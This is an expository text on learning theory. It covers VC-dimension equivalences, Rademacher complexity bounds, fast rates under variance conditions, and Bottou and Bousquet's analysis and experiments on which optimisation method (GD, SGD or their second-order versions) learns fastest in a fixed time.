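A class is distribution-free learnable if some algorithm can get within any ε of the best error rate in the class, with probability at least 1 − δ, from a number of examples that depends on ε and δ but not on P. For binary classification with the 0–1 loss, and leaving aside technical conditions on measurability, the following statements are equivalent:

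- F has a finite VC dimension.
- Uniform convergence holds in F, with a sample size that works for every distribution.
- F is distribution-free learnable.
- Every empirical risk minimiser learns F in this sense.

Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues proved in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* that the first and third are equivalent in the special case where some rule in the class makes no errors. One of their examples is learning what "medium build" means from a list of men's heights and weights. The true rule is a rectangle, with weight between 150 and 185 pounds and height between 5′4″ and 6′0″. The learner knows only that the rule is a rectangle of this kind, and predicts with the smallest one that contains all the medium-build men in the sample.

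This smaller rectangle always lies inside the true one, so it misclassifies only men in the border between the two. We can draw four strips along the inner sides of the true rectangle, each just wide enough to have probability ε/4. If the sample includes a man from every strip, the border lies within the strips and the error rate is at most ε. The sample misses a given strip with probability at most (1 − ε/4)^n, so by the union bound over the four strips, (4/ε)·ln(4/δ) examples are enough. For an error rate of 5% with 95% confidence, that is 351 men, whatever the distribution of heights and weights.

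Rectangles have a VC dimension of 4. The general bound from Blumer and colleagues, which uses only the VC dimension, requires a sample of 5,135 men, almost 15 times as many. But it covers any class with that VC dimension and any algorithm that returns a rule in the class that makes no training errors.

A finite VC dimension implies uniform convergence, and the factor-of-two argument then shows that empirical risk minimisation works. Conversely, no algorithm can learn a class with an infinite VC dimension. For any sample size n, such a class shatters some set of 2n points. Let P be the uniform distribution over these points, and let fair coin flips decide their true labels. Some classifier in the class gets every label right, but the learner sees at most n of the points and can only guess the labels of the others, so its error rate is at least 25% on average. At least one fixed choice of labels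 must therefore give an average error rate of 25% or more.

A similar argument gives a lower bound when h is finite. Petersen and Zech state that for every algorithm and every n, there is a distribution for which, with probability at least 1/64, the error rate exceeds the best in F by more than √(h/(320n)). Getting reliably within ε of the best therefore takes at least h/(320ε²) examples. The upper bound without its logarithm is also proportional to h/ε² for a fixed δ, so the two differ only by a constant, although a large one. For the Reuters class, the lower bound on the excess error is 1.4 percentage points.

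Learning requires fewer examples if some classifier in F makes no errors. For this case, *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* (Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues) proves a lower bound proportional to (h + ln(1/δ))/ε. The known upper bound for algorithms that make no training errors is the same except that h is multiplied by ln(1/ε).

The equivalence is specific to problems such as binary classification. Some other problems are learnable although uniform convergence fails.

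### What the bound does not depend on

The width of the VC bound depends only on h, n and δ, not on the distribution, the particular sample or the training algorithm. An engineer could therefore calculate it before collecting any data.

The bound has to hold for every distribution, including one that generates only one-word stories, and real news may be far easier. Uniform convergence holds even for the sine family if P produces only k different values of x, since the class can then label a sample in at most 2^k ways, however large n is. Vapnik and Chervonenkis also gave an exact condition for a single distribution. They averaged, over random samples of n points, the logarithm of the number of labellings that the class produces on the sample. Uniform convergence holds for that distribution if and only if this average, divided by n, goes to zero. Kulkarni (1989), in *On Metric Entropy, Vapnik-Chervonenkis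 Dimension, and Learnability for a Class of Distributions*, attributes a separate characterisation of learnability under one known distribution to Benedek and Itai.

The particular sample doesn't matter either, apart from its size. If the 781,265 Reuters stories were copies of 1,000 texts, linear classifiers could produce at most 2^1000 labellings of them, far fewer than the lemma allows for, but the width of the bound would stay at 0.68. It would also stay the same if the editors had assigned the topic codes at random.

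Finally, the bound covers every classifier in F, however it was found, so ten steps of gradient descent from zero come with the same guarantee as a deliberate search for the classifier with the largest gap. This is useful because training on the log loss may not return the classifier with the fewest training errors, and the bound still applies to the one it returns. But the bound must also allow for weights that no sensible training method would choose. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, makes this criticism of VC bounds for neural networks, where the count includes labellings that gradient-based training may never reach.

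## Rademacher complexity and faster rates

The VC bound depends on the number of training stories but not on their content. Rademacher complexity instead measures how well the functions in a class can fit random labels on the actual sample. It is named after the mathematician Hans Rademacher. Probabilists had long used it before several researchers proposed it as a measure of complexity for learning, as Bartlett, Bousquet and Mendelson (2005) recount in *Local Rademacher complexities*.

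### A calculation with three points

Take a sample S of n points and draw a random sign σ_i for each, +1 or −1 with equal probability. The empirical Rademacher complexity of a class F is

Rad_S(F) = average over the signs of the largest value, over f in F, of (1/n)·[σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ)].

Averaging this over random samples of size n gives the Rademacher complexity Rad_n(F). Some authors take absolute values or use 2/n instead of 1/n, which changes the constants in their theorems.

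Threshold rules label a number positive if it is at most a. On three different points they produce four labellings: −−−, +−−, ++− and +++. Of the eight equally likely sign patterns, four match a labelling exactly, which gives a value of 1. Each of the other four differs from the nearest labelling in one place, which gives (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 1/3. The complexity is the average, 2/3.

Intervals can match every pattern except +−+, so their complexity on the same points is 0.92. A single classifier has complexity 0, and a class that produces every labelling has complexity 1. Complexity also depends on the sample. If the three points coincide, every threshold rule must give them all the same label, and the complexity of the class drops from 2/3 to 1/2.

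For a classifier with outputs ±1, the correlation with a given sign pattern is 1 minus twice the error rate when those signs are the labels. Rad_S(F) is therefore 1 minus twice the lowest training error on random labels, averaged over draws of the labels. The best of the 1,024 coin-flip predictors gets about 34% of 100 random labels wrong, so that class has a complexity of about 0.32.

An engineer could in principle measure the complexity of a class by training on random labels instead of the real ones. Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, show that one set of random labels is enough for a good estimate. With 10,000 examples, the estimate is within 0.03 of Rad_n(F) with 95% confidence. But the experiment needs the exact minimum of the training error, which is typically hard to compute, as Mohri notes in *Foundations of Machine Learning*. An optimiser that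 stops early would make the class look simpler than it is.

### Symmetrisation and the standard bound

Suppose that losses lie between 0 and 1, and let ℓ∘F be the class of functions that map an example (x, y) to the loss of some f in F. Let G be the largest value of E(f) − E_n(f) over all f in F. The proof first bounds the average of G over random training sets and then shows that G is rarely much above its average.

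It begins with a ghost sample, as the Vapnik–Chervonenkis proof does. The expected risk E(f) is the average of f's empirical risk on n new examples. Since the maximum of an average is at most the average of the maximum, the average of G is at most the average of

max over f of (1/n)·[(ℓ′₁ − ℓ₁) + … + (ℓ′ₙ − ℓₙ)],

where ℓ_i is the loss of f on training example i and ℓ′_i its loss on ghost example i.

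Swapping training example i with ghost example i reverses the sign of the i-th difference, but it doesn't change their joint distribution because both are independent draws from P. In the step called symmetrisation, a separate fair coin flip decides whether to swap each pair. This multiplies the i-th difference by a random sign σ_i and leaves the expectation unchanged.

The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima, so we can separate the ghost losses from the training losses. Each part contributes Rad_n(ℓ∘F), so the average of G is at most 2·Rad_n(ℓ∘F).

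The last step uses McDiarmid's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's from averages to any function of independent variables that no single variable affects much. If changing one of n variables changes the function by at most 1/n, the function exceeds its average by t or more with probability at most e^(−2nt²). Replacing one training example changes every E_n(f) by at most 1/n, so it changes G by no more than that. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

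E(f) ≤ E_n(f) + 2·Rad_n(ℓ∘F) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

The same inequality, applied to the complexity itself, gives a version that depends only on the sample:

E(f) ≤ E_n(f) + 2·Rad_S(ℓ∘F) + 3·√( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ).

The last term doesn't grow with the size of the class. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, it is 0.012 in the first version and 0.041 in the second.

For the 0–1 loss, the factor of 2 cancels. The loss of a classifier with outputs ±1 is (1 − y·f(x))/2. The constant ½ averages to zero against the random signs, and a random sign multiplied by a label is still a random sign, so Rad_S(ℓ∘F) is half of Rad_S(F). For the 1,024 predictors and 100 stories, the theorem therefore bounds the average gap by 0.32. This is twice the actual value of 0.16 because of the step in the proof that separates the two samples.

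Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, wrote out the argument for the proof assistant Lean, which checks every step by computer. The maximum over an uncountable class need not be a well-defined random variable, so they had to state conditions that ensure it is one, which textbooks usually leave implicit.

### Linear predictors without the dimension

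The Rademacher complexity of linear predictors has a simple bound. Let F be the functions x ↦ w·x with ‖w‖ ≤ B, and suppose that every input satisfies ‖x_i‖ ≤ R. For fixed signs, let v = σ₁x₁ + … + σₙxₙ. The sum in the definition is then w·v. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its largest value over F is B·‖v‖, attained when w has length B and points in the direction of v.

It remains to find the average length of v. Its squared length is

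‖v‖² = ‖x₁‖² + … + ‖xₙ‖² + the sum of σ_iσ_j·(x_i·x_j) over all i ≠ j.

The product σ_iσ_j is +1 as often as −1, so the cross terms average to zero and the average of ‖v‖² is at most nR². The average length is at most the square root of that, R√n. Multiplying by B and dividing by n gives

Rad_S(F) ≤ BR/√n.

The vector v is the end point of a random walk of n steps, which typically ends within about R√n of its start, whether in a plane or in a space with 47,152 dimensions. The bound therefore does not depend on the number of weights, d. Kakade, Sridharan and Tewari, in *On the Complexity of Linear Prediction*, note that such bounds extend to spaces of infinite dimension. VC theory gives no bound for unrestricted linear classifiers in such a space, because their VC dimension is infinite.

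### Contraction and margins

BR/√n bounds the complexity of the scores, but the theorem needs the complexity of the losses. By the contraction lemma, if the loss is a function φ of the score with slope at most L, then the complexity of the losses is at most L times that of the scores. Bartlett and Mendelson take the lemma from Ledoux and Talagrand, in a form with absolute values and an extra factor of 2.

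The proof replaces φ one example at a time. For the first example, let A(f) stand for all the other terms of the sum. Averaging over σ₁ = +1 and σ₁ = −1 gives half the largest value, over pairs f and g in F, of

φ(f(x₁)) − φ(g(x₁)) + A(f) + A(g).

The difference of the first two terms is at most L·|f(x₁) − g(x₁)|. We can drop the absolute value because swapping f and g reverses the sign of f(x₁) − g(x₁) and leaves the rest of the expression unchanged. The resulting bound is the original expression with L·f(x₁) in place of φ(f(x₁)). Repeating this step for each remaining example proves the lemma. The proof allows a different φ for each example, so φ can depend on the label.

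The log loss has slope at most 1 as a function of the score, so the complexity of a linear classifier's log losses is at most BR/√n. The 0–1 loss jumps at a score of zero, so the lemma doesn't apply to it directly. Margin bounds replace it with a loss that has no jump.

The margin of a classifier on an example is y·s, the label times the score. It is positive if the label is right, and larger the further the score is from zero. Choose a γ > 0 and define a ramp loss that is 1 for margins below 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at a margin of γ, and stays there. Its slope is at most 1/γ, and it is never below the 0–1 loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, every linear classifier with ‖w‖ ≤ B therefore satisfies

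error rate ≤ (share of training examples with margin below γ) + 2BR/(γ√n) + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For example, suppose that every Reuters story vector has length 1, that the weight vector has length at most 20, and that 8% of the 781,265 training stories have a margin below 1. The error rate is then at most 8% + 4.53% + 0.14% = 12.67%, with 95% confidence. The middle term would be 5 percentage points with 640,000 stories. For the VC bound to add the same amount to the training error, it would take about 380 million stories.

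The improvement depends on the data, because a classifier with many small margins gets no useful guarantee. Rescaling the weights doesn't help, since doubling w doubles both the margins and B. The formula also requires choosing γ in advance. Kakade and colleagues give a version that holds for all γ at once, with 4 in place of 2 and a small additional term. They note that such bounds have been used to explain the performance of support vector machines. Training a support vector machine minimises the hinge loss, which penalises margins below 1, plus a penalty on ‖w‖, so it keeps both main terms of the bound small.

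Koltchinskii and Panchenko's *Empirical margin distributions and bounding the generalization error of combined classifiers* developed margin bounds for classifiers that take a weighted vote among many simple rules. Rademacher complexity suits such votes well because a class has the same complexity as the set of all weighted averages of its members. For given signs, the sum in the definition is linear in the voting weights, so no weighted average of rules can give a larger sum than the best single rule. The complexity stays the same even though a vote among thousands of threshold rules can produce far more labellings than one rule can.

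### Massart's lemma and the link to VC dimension

Massart's lemma bounds the complexity of N functions with values between −1 and 1:

Rad_S(F) ≤ √( 2·ln N / n ).

To prove the lemma, let X_f = (1/n)·[σ₁f(x₁) + … + σₙf(xₙ)] for each function f, and take any t > 0. Then e^(t·max X_f) is at most the sum of e^(t·X_f) over all N functions, and the average of each term is at most e^(t²/(2n)). Taking logarithms shows that the average of the largest X_f is at most (ln N)/t + t/(2n). Choosing t = √(2n·ln N) minimises this bound and gives the lemma. For the 1,024 predictors and 100 stories, the bound is 0.37 and the actual complexity is about 0.32.

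On a fixed sample, an infinite class of classifiers has only as many distinct members as it has labellings, at most m(n). With the Sauer–Shelah lemma, this gives

Rad_S(F) ≤ √( 2·ln m(n) / n ) ≤ √( 2h·ln(en/h) / n ).

Substituting the right-hand side into the theorem for the 0–1 loss gives exactly the version of the VC bound with better constants. The Rademacher bound is therefore never looser than that VC bound, and it is much tighter on an easy sample. For example, if the 781,265 stories were copies of 1,000 texts, the complexity would be at most 0.042, compared with 0.68 for the VC bound. Like the VC bound, however, Rad_S(F) does not depend on the true labels.

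Massart's lemma also applies when the absolute values of the weights add up to at most B₁ and no entry of x exceeds R₁ in absolute value. The best choice then puts all the weight on a single word, with a positive or negative sign, so only 2d cases matter. The complexity is at most B₁R₁·√(2·ln(2d)/n). This bound does depend on the dimension d, but only logarithmically. For the 47,152 Reuters words, the factor √(2·ln(2d)) is 4.8.

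### Chaining

The bound from Massart's lemma contains a factor ln(en/h) because the proof treats all labellings as unrelated, even those that differ on only one story. Chaining takes their similarity into account.

Define the distance between two functions as the root-mean-square difference of their values on the sample. Let N(u) be the smallest number of functions in F such that every member of F is within distance u of one of them. Chaining approximates each f by the nearest member of a coarse set of this kind, then by the nearest member of a set that is twice as fine, and so on. At fine scales there are many possible steps from one approximation to the next, but the steps are short, and Massart's bound is proportional to their length. Adding up the bounds for all scales gives Dudley's entropy integral, which Sonoda and colleagues prove in the form

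Rad_S(F) ≤ 4ε + (12/√n) · ∫ √(ln N(u)) du, with u running from ε to c/2.

Here c is an upper limit on the root-mean-square size of the functions, and ε is any positive number below c/2.

For classifiers with VC dimension h, David Haussler showed that ln N(u) is at most roughly h·ln(22/u²). This bound doesn't depend on n, and the integral stays finite as ε goes to zero. The complexity is therefore at most a constant times √(h/n), without the logarithm.

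With the constants above, however, the bound is about 15·√(h/n). The version with the logarithm is 2.8·√(h/n) for the Reuters classifier, and it stays smaller for any dataset that could exist. Bottou and Bousquet use chaining because it makes the bound shrink faster. They start from E_est ≤ c·√(d/n) for a model with d parameters, where c is an unspecified constant that may change from line to line.

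### Why the square-root rate is often pessimistic

Bottou and Bousquet call this rate pessimistic "in many important cases". One reason is that low error rates are easier to estimate than high ones. On 10,000 examples, the observed error rate of a classifier with a true error rate of 50% has a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. At a true rate of 0.1% it is only 0.03 points, but Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound in both cases.

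Relative-deviation bounds do. With probability at least 1 − e^(−τ), every f in F satisfies

E(f) − E_n(f) ≤ A·√E(f), where A² = c·[ (d/n)·ln(n/d) + τ/n ].

If f makes no training errors, this becomes E(f) ≤ A·√E(f), and dividing by √E(f) and squaring gives E(f) ≤ A². The error rate then falls roughly as 1/n instead of 1/√n, which is why the learner of "medium build" needed a number of men proportional to 1/ε rather than 1/ε². If f is an approximate minimiser with a training error of at most ρ, √E(f) satisfies a quadratic inequality, which gives E(f) ≤ A² + 2ρ.

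Most problems have no perfect classifier. If the best one in the class has an error rate of 5%, the right-hand side of the relative bound is at least 0.22·A, which again shrinks only as 1/√n. But training only requires comparing classifiers, and the difference between two error rates can be estimated far more precisely than either rate. Suppose that f and f∗_F disagree on 1% of stories. In a sample of 10,000, only the 100 or so stories on which they disagree affect the difference between their observed error rates. That difference therefore has a standard deviation of at most 0.1 percentage points, compared with about 0.2 for each error rate on its own.

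### The variance condition

The comparison becomes more precise as f approaches f∗_F if the losses of the two predictors become similar. The variance condition requires this. For some α between ½ and 1, every f in F must satisfy

average of [ℓ(f(x), y) − ℓ(f∗_F(x), y)]² ≤ c·[E(f) − E(f∗_F)]^(2 − 1/α).

When α = 1, the variance of the difference is at most proportional to the excess risk. When α = ½, the exponent is 0, so every bounded loss satisfies the condition.

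A rough calculation shows how α determines the rate. Let r be the amount by which the expected risk of the exact minimiser f_n exceeds that of f∗_F, and let D = (d/n)·ln(n/d). On the training set f_n does at least as well as f∗_F, so r can't be much larger than the sampling error of the comparison, which is about √(variance × D). Hence r² is at most about c·r^(2 − 1/α)·D. Dividing by r^(2 − 1/α) leaves r^(1/α) ≤ c·D, which means that r is at most of order D^α. The general result that Bottou and Bousquet quote has this form:

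E_app + E_est ≤ c·( E_app + [ (d/n)·ln(n/d) ]^α ).

The constant c also multiplies the approximation error. If c is 2 and the approximation error is 2 percentage points, the bound never goes below 4 percentage points, however much data there is.

The condition can come from the loss function. Take squared loss, with labels and predictions between −1 and 1, and a class that contains every weighted average of its members. The difference between the losses of f and f∗_F is (f − f∗_F)·(f + f∗_F − 2y), and its square is at most 16·(f − f∗_F)². In such a class the excess risk is at least the average of (f − f∗_F)², so the condition holds with α = 1 and c = 16. Predicting a number that is 0.6 or 1.4 is an example, with an estimation error of 0.16/n after n observations. Other strictly convex losses also give fast rates. The hinge loss consists of two straight pieces, so it lacks this curvature.

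For the 0–1 loss, the condition depends on how ambiguous the examples are. Let p(x) be the probability that a story x belongs to CCAT, and suppose that F contains the best possible classifier f∗, which always predicts the more probable label. Where f disagrees with f∗, its chance of an error is higher by |2p(x) − 1|. This is 0.8 if 90% of editors would agree on the label, and 0.02 if only 51% would. The losses of f and f∗ differ by 1 wherever they disagree, so the average squared difference is the probability that they disagree. If at least 90% of editors would agree on every story's label, that probability is at most the excess risk divided by 0.8, and α = 1. If many stories are close to 50–50, a classifier can disagree with f∗ on all of them with almost no excess risk, and the comparison stays noisy.

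Tsybakov's noise condition covers the cases in between. It requires the probability that a story has |2p(x) − 1| ≤ t to be at most a constant times t^q, for some q ≥ 0. This leads to α = (q + 1)/(q + 2), so α is ½ for q = 0, 2/3 for q = 1, and approaches 1 as q grows. A problem without errors is an extreme case, because p(x) is always 0 or 1.

The noise condition is hard to check in practice. The second Reuters editors changed a code on about one story in thirteen, but we can't tell from that figure whether the disagreement was spread thinly over clear stories or concentrated on ambiguous ones. The lower bound of √(h/(320n)) is consistent with the faster rates because it concerns the worst distribution for each n, and the hard distributions have labels that are nearly coin flips.

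### Local Rademacher complexity

To prove these rates, Bartlett and colleagues use the local Rademacher complexity, which is the complexity of only those functions whose variance is at most r. In a noisy problem, these functions are the differences in loss between f and f∗_F. According to Bartlett and colleagues, bounds based on the complexity of the whole class can't shrink faster than 1/√n, because the class includes many functions with large errors that training is unlikely to pick.

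The argument improves a bound repeatedly. Suppose, ignoring constants, that α = 1 and that the functions with variance at most r have complexity √(r·D), with D = 0.01. At first we know only that r is at most 1, so the complexity of the whole class limits the excess risk to √D = 0.1. By the variance condition, only functions with variance up to 0.1 still matter, and their complexity lowers the limit to √(0.1 × 0.01) = 0.032. Repeating this step gives 0.018, then 0.013, and the bound falls from √D towards D = 0.01, the fixed point at which the complexity equals r.

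Koltchinskii and Panchenko had used such an iteration for problems with a perfect predictor. Bartlett and colleagues reach the fixed point r∗ without iterating. In one version of their proof, they cut the class into slices by variance, bound the complexity of each slice, and show that r∗ controls all the slices together. The resulting theorem says that, with high probability, every f in F satisfies

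E(f) − E(f∗_F) ≤ 2·[E_n(f) − E_n(f∗_F)] + c·r∗ + c/n.

The factor of 2, which could be any number above 1, does little to weaken the bound, because the bracket is at most zero for the exact minimiser and at most ρ for a ρ-approximate minimiser. The constants are less convenient. The constant in front of r∗ contains a factor of 704, or of 6 if the complexity is measured on a slightly larger class.

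Localisation has since become routine. *Distributional Off-Policy Evaluation with Deep Quantile Process Regression* (2026) calls it the standard technique. *Fast Statistical Rates for Flow Matching without Curvature Assumptions* (2026) applies localisation to flow matching, a method for training generative models, using an approximate version of the variance condition.

### How much the exponent matters

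With the constant set to 1, the term [(d/n)·ln(n/d)]^α has the following values:

| Examples per parameter (n/d) | α = 1/2 | α = 2/3 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.23 |
| 100 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.046 |
| 1,000 | 0.083 | 0.036 | 0.0069 |
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 0.0095 | 0.00092 |

Reaching a value of 0.01 takes about 650 examples per parameter if α = 1 and about 117,000 if α = ½. Halving that value to 0.005 takes 2.3 times as many examples if α = 1 and 4.5 times as many if α = ½.

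With the Reuters training set's 17 examples per parameter, the formula gives 0.41 for α = ½ and 0.17 for α = 1. Both are well above the classifier's entire test error of about 0.06, so even the fast rate is useful only for showing how the error scales.

An optimiser that stops at tolerance ρ adds a third term to the bound:

E_app + E_est + E_opt ≤ c·( E_app + [ (d/n)·ln(n/d) ]^α + ρ ).

As with the simpler bound, ρ need not be much smaller than the sampling term. But the optimisation has to be more exact when the estimation error shrinks faster. With 1,000 examples per parameter, the optimiser can stop at a tolerance of about 0.08 if α = ½, but must reach about 0.007 if α = 1.

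## Which optimisation method learns fastest in a fixed time

When computing time is the limit, the best optimisation method is the one that reaches the lowest expected risk within the time budget, which may not be the one that minimises the empirical risk fastest. Bottou and Bousquet compared four methods by this standard. They worked out how small the tolerance ρ must be for a given excess error, then how long each method takes to reach that tolerance.

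### How exact the minimum has to be

The expected risk of a ρ-approximate minimiser exceeds that of the best predictor in the class by at most ρ plus twice the largest generalisation gap in the class. For a linear class with d parameters, that gap is at most c·√(d/n) on average, so

E_est + E_opt ≤ c·(ρ + √(d/n)).

The calculation behind the faster rates changes little. The difference in expected risk is now at most ρ plus the sampling error of the comparison between the two predictors. If ρ is the larger of these terms, the difference is at most 2ρ. Otherwise it is at most twice the sampling error, which gives the same rate as for the exact minimiser. In both cases

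E_est + E_opt ≤ c·(ρ + [(d/n)·ln(n/d)]^α),

with an α between ½ and 1 that depends on the loss and on how ambiguous the examples are.

Suppose that the statistical term, the one with n in it, is 0.01. Lowering ρ from 0.1 to 0.01 reduces the sum from 0.11 to 0.02. Lowering it to 0.001 gives 0.011, and no amount of further optimisation gets below 0.01. Once ρ equals the statistical term, more accuracy can at best halve the bound. Bottou and Bousquet ignore constant factors, so they set the two terms equal. An excess error of order ε, on top of the approximation error, then requires

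ρ = ε and n = (d/ε^(1/α))·ln(1/ε).

The formula for n comes from setting the statistical term equal to ε.

### How long gradient descent takes

The analysis assumes that the empirical risk is convex, with a single minimum w_n. It also assumes that the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, has only positive eigenvalues at w_n. The smallest and largest, λ_min and λ_max, bound the curvature there in every direction, and their ratio κ = λ_max/λ_min is the condition number.

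Close to the minimum the risk is approximately quadratic, so we can follow each eigenvector of H separately. At distance u from the minimum in a direction with curvature λ, the gradient is λu, so a GD step changes u to (1 − ηλ)u. With a step size of η = 1/λ_max, one step removes all of the distance in the steepest direction but leaves a fraction 1 − 1/κ of it in the flattest.

The gap between the empirical risk and its minimum is proportional to u², so each step multiplies the gap by at most (1 − 1/κ)², which is less than e^(−2/κ). GD therefore reduces the gap to ρ in at most (κ/2)·ln(r₀/ρ) steps, where r₀ is the initial gap. With κ = 10, each additional decimal digit of accuracy takes about 12 steps.

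A step takes nd operations. Leaving out constants, the time to reach ρ is ndκ·ln(1/ρ). Substituting ρ = ε and the required n gives the time to reach an excess error of ε:

(d²κ/ε^(1/α))·ln²(1/ε).

One of the two logarithms comes from the number of steps and the other from the number of examples.

### How long stochastic gradient descent takes

The time SGD needs depends on how much the gradients of individual examples differ. At w_n these gradients average to zero, but a story that the classifier gets wrong still has a large gradient. The constant ν is an upper bound on the sum of g/λ over all d directions, where λ is the curvature in a direction and g is the average squared gradient in that direction at w_n. This sum is the trace of GH⁻¹, where G is the covariance matrix of the gradients. For the log loss, ν is about d if the model describes the label probabilities correctly, because g and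 λ are then equal in every direction.

Bottou and Bousquet let the step size shrink as η/t at step t, with η = 1/λ_min. Write a = λ/λ_min, which is at least 1. Step t multiplies u by 1 − a/t and adds noise with variance g/(λ_min·t)², so the average squared distance m_t follows

m_{t+1} = (1 − a/t)²·m_t + g/(λ_min²·t²).

For large t, the solution is approximately C/t. At each step, the multiplication removes about 2aC/t² and the noise adds g/(λ_min²·t²). The net decrease must equal the decrease in C/t, which is about C/t², so C = g/(λ_min²·(2a − 1)). The influence of the starting point fades at least as fast as 1/t², so it does not affect the leading term.

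The direction contributes (λ/2)·m_t to the empirical risk. Since 2a − 1 is at least 1, this is at most λg/(2λ_min²·t). And λg is λ² times g/λ, so it is at most λ_max² times g/λ. Adding up all the directions gives

empirical risk above the minimum ≤ νκ²/(2t).

Bottou and Bousquet state the bound without the factor of ½, so SGD reaches ρ after about νκ²/ρ steps. Each step takes d operations, so the total is about dνκ²/ε when ρ = ε.

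The number of examples does not appear in this result. If the training set is large enough, SGD gets within ρ of the minimum for the whole set before it has seen every example. Bottou and Bousquet therefore call the result "a kind of generalization bound".

### Using the curvature

Second-order GD multiplies the gradient by H⁻¹, which divides the step in each direction by the curvature there. If the risk is exactly quadratic, one step reaches the minimum. Otherwise, each step leaves a distance proportional to the square of the previous distance, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles. The number of steps therefore grows only as ln ln(1/ρ). Each step takes nd operations to compute the gradient and d² to multiply it by H⁻¹.

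Second-order SGD does the same with the gradient of a single example. This sets a = 1 in every direction, so the calculation above gives ν/(2t), without κ. But the matrix multiplication raises the computation per step from d to d².

The following table leaves out constant factors. The last column gives the time until the excess error is at most a constant times E_app + ε.

| | Operations per step | Steps to reach ρ | Time to reach ρ | Time to reach ε |
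|---|---|---|---|---|
| GD | nd | κ·ln(1/ρ) | ndκ·ln(1/ρ) | (d²κ/ε^(1/α))·ln²(1/ε) |
| Second-order GD | d² + nd | ln ln(1/ρ) | (d² + nd)·ln ln(1/ρ) | (d²/ε^(1/α))·ln(1/ε)·ln ln(1/ε) |
| SGD | d | νκ²/ρ | dνκ²/ρ | dνκ²/ε |
| Second-order SGD | d² | ν/ρ | d²ν/ρ | d²ν/ε |

In the fourth column, which measures optimisation alone, ten times the accuracy takes the stochastic methods ten times as long, whereas GD needs only a few more steps. But the stochastic methods have the best dependence on ε in the last column. Their time there doesn't depend on α either, because a slower statistical rate calls for more examples, and the number of examples doesn't affect their time. Using curvature improves the constants and logarithms but doesn't change the power of ε.

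### A numerical comparison

Suppose that ν = d and that the target is ε = 0.01. Ignoring constants, the formulas give the following times, in units of d² operations:

| | κ = 10, α = ½ | κ = 10, α = 1 | κ = 100, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GD | 2,120,000 | 21,200 | 212,000 |
| Second-order GD | 70,300 | 703 | 703 |
| SGD | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

With κ = 10, GD takes about 210 times as long as SGD if α = ½, but only about twice as long if α = 1. With κ = 100 and α = 1, GD is almost five times as fast as SGD. Second-order SGD takes 100·d units in every column, or 4.7 million for the 47,152 Reuters weights. It is faster than plain SGD only if d is smaller than κ².

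GD's advantage at κ = 100 depends on the factor κ², which a more careful calculation can reduce to κ. The derivation used only 2a − 1 ≥ 1, but 2a − 1 ≥ a also holds, which gives νκ/(2t) instead of νκ²/(2t). SGD would then take 10,000 units at κ = 100, and GD would be about 21 times slower.

Second-order GD has the lowest times when α = 1. But the table assumes that the Hessian at the minimum is known in advance, which Bottou and Bousquet concede is optimistic. For the Reuters classifier, this matrix has 2.2 billion entries. Computing it once takes about n·d² operations, which at α = 1 would add some 22 million units to the method's time of 703.

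### The experiments

The 2011 chapter by Bottou and Bousquet compares SGD with specialised programs on the Reuters task, where the objective is the empirical risk plus the regularisation penalty. For the hinge loss, it compares SGD with SVMLight, which adjusts how strongly a few examples at a time influence the classifier, and SVMPerf, which approximates the risk from below with a growing set of planes. For the log loss, it compares SGD with TRON, a second-order method.

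| Loss | Method | Training time (seconds) | Final objective | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, λ = 10⁻⁴ | SVMLight | 23,642 | 0.2275 | 6.02% |
| | SVMPerf | 66 | 0.2278 | 6.03% |
| | SGD | 1.4 | 0.2275 | 6.02% |
| Log, λ = 10⁻⁵ | TRON, ρ = 0.01 | 30 | 0.18907 | 5.68% |
| | TRON, ρ = 0.001 | 44 | 0.18890 | 5.70% |
| | SGD | 2.3 | 0.18893 | 5.66% |

SVMLight took more than six and a half hours to reach a result that SGD reached in 1.4 seconds. The test errors are practically the same. The largest difference for the log loss, between 5.66% and 5.70%, amounts to about nine of the 23,149 test stories.

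Bottou and Bousquet also plotted training time against the accuracy of the minimum. TRON reached ten digits of accuracy in less than a minute. SGD was faster at first but couldn't reach that accuracy. But the loss on the test stories stopped falling long before TRON overtook SGD. This illustrates the balancing rule, since the additional digits improved only the fit to the training set.

The table also shows why conjugate gradients, with only one second, did better on 30,000 stories than on the full set. Each additional example makes every step of the method slower, as it does for GD but not for SGD.

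The other task was CoNLL 2000, a benchmark for dividing sentences into segments such as noun phrases and verb phrases. The training set has 8,936 sentences with 106,978 segments. The model, a conditional random field with 1,679,700 parameters, labelled all the words of a sentence jointly. The standard program used L-BFGS, which estimates curvature from recent gradients, and took 4,335 seconds. SGD took 568 seconds. Its final training objective was 0.6% worse (9,098 against 9,042), but its test F1 score was 93.75 against 93.74. F1 combines the share of predicted segments that are right with the share of true segments that the model finds.

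These results confirm that SGD can learn much faster than good optimisers, but they don't test the table directly. None of the runs used plain GD or measured how the time grows as ε shrinks, and the programs differ in many details besides the method. On CoNLL 2000, the model has about 16 parameters per training segment, so √(d/n) is far above 1 and the bound is uninformative about the result.

### How far the argument holds

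The table compares upper bounds, and a method with a worse bound may still be faster. On the Reuters task, the bound for SGD is extremely loose. If every story vector has length 1, the curvature of the log loss is at most ¼ in any direction, and the penalty with λ = 10⁻⁵ guarantees a curvature of at least 10⁻⁵, so the condition number κ could be as high as 25,000. Even with ν = 1, the bound νκ²/ρ is then 625 billion steps for a tolerance of ρ = 0.001. In the experiment, SGD came within 0.00003 of TRON's more exact result in 2.3 seconds, time for at most tens of millions of steps.

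The comparison at α = ½ also treats the two methods unequally. The number of examples for GD comes from a uniform bound, which doesn't use the curvature at the minimum, while the number of SGD steps depends on that curvature. In the numerical example, GD makes repeated passes over 46,000·d examples, whereas SGD reaches the target after processing at most 10,000·d.

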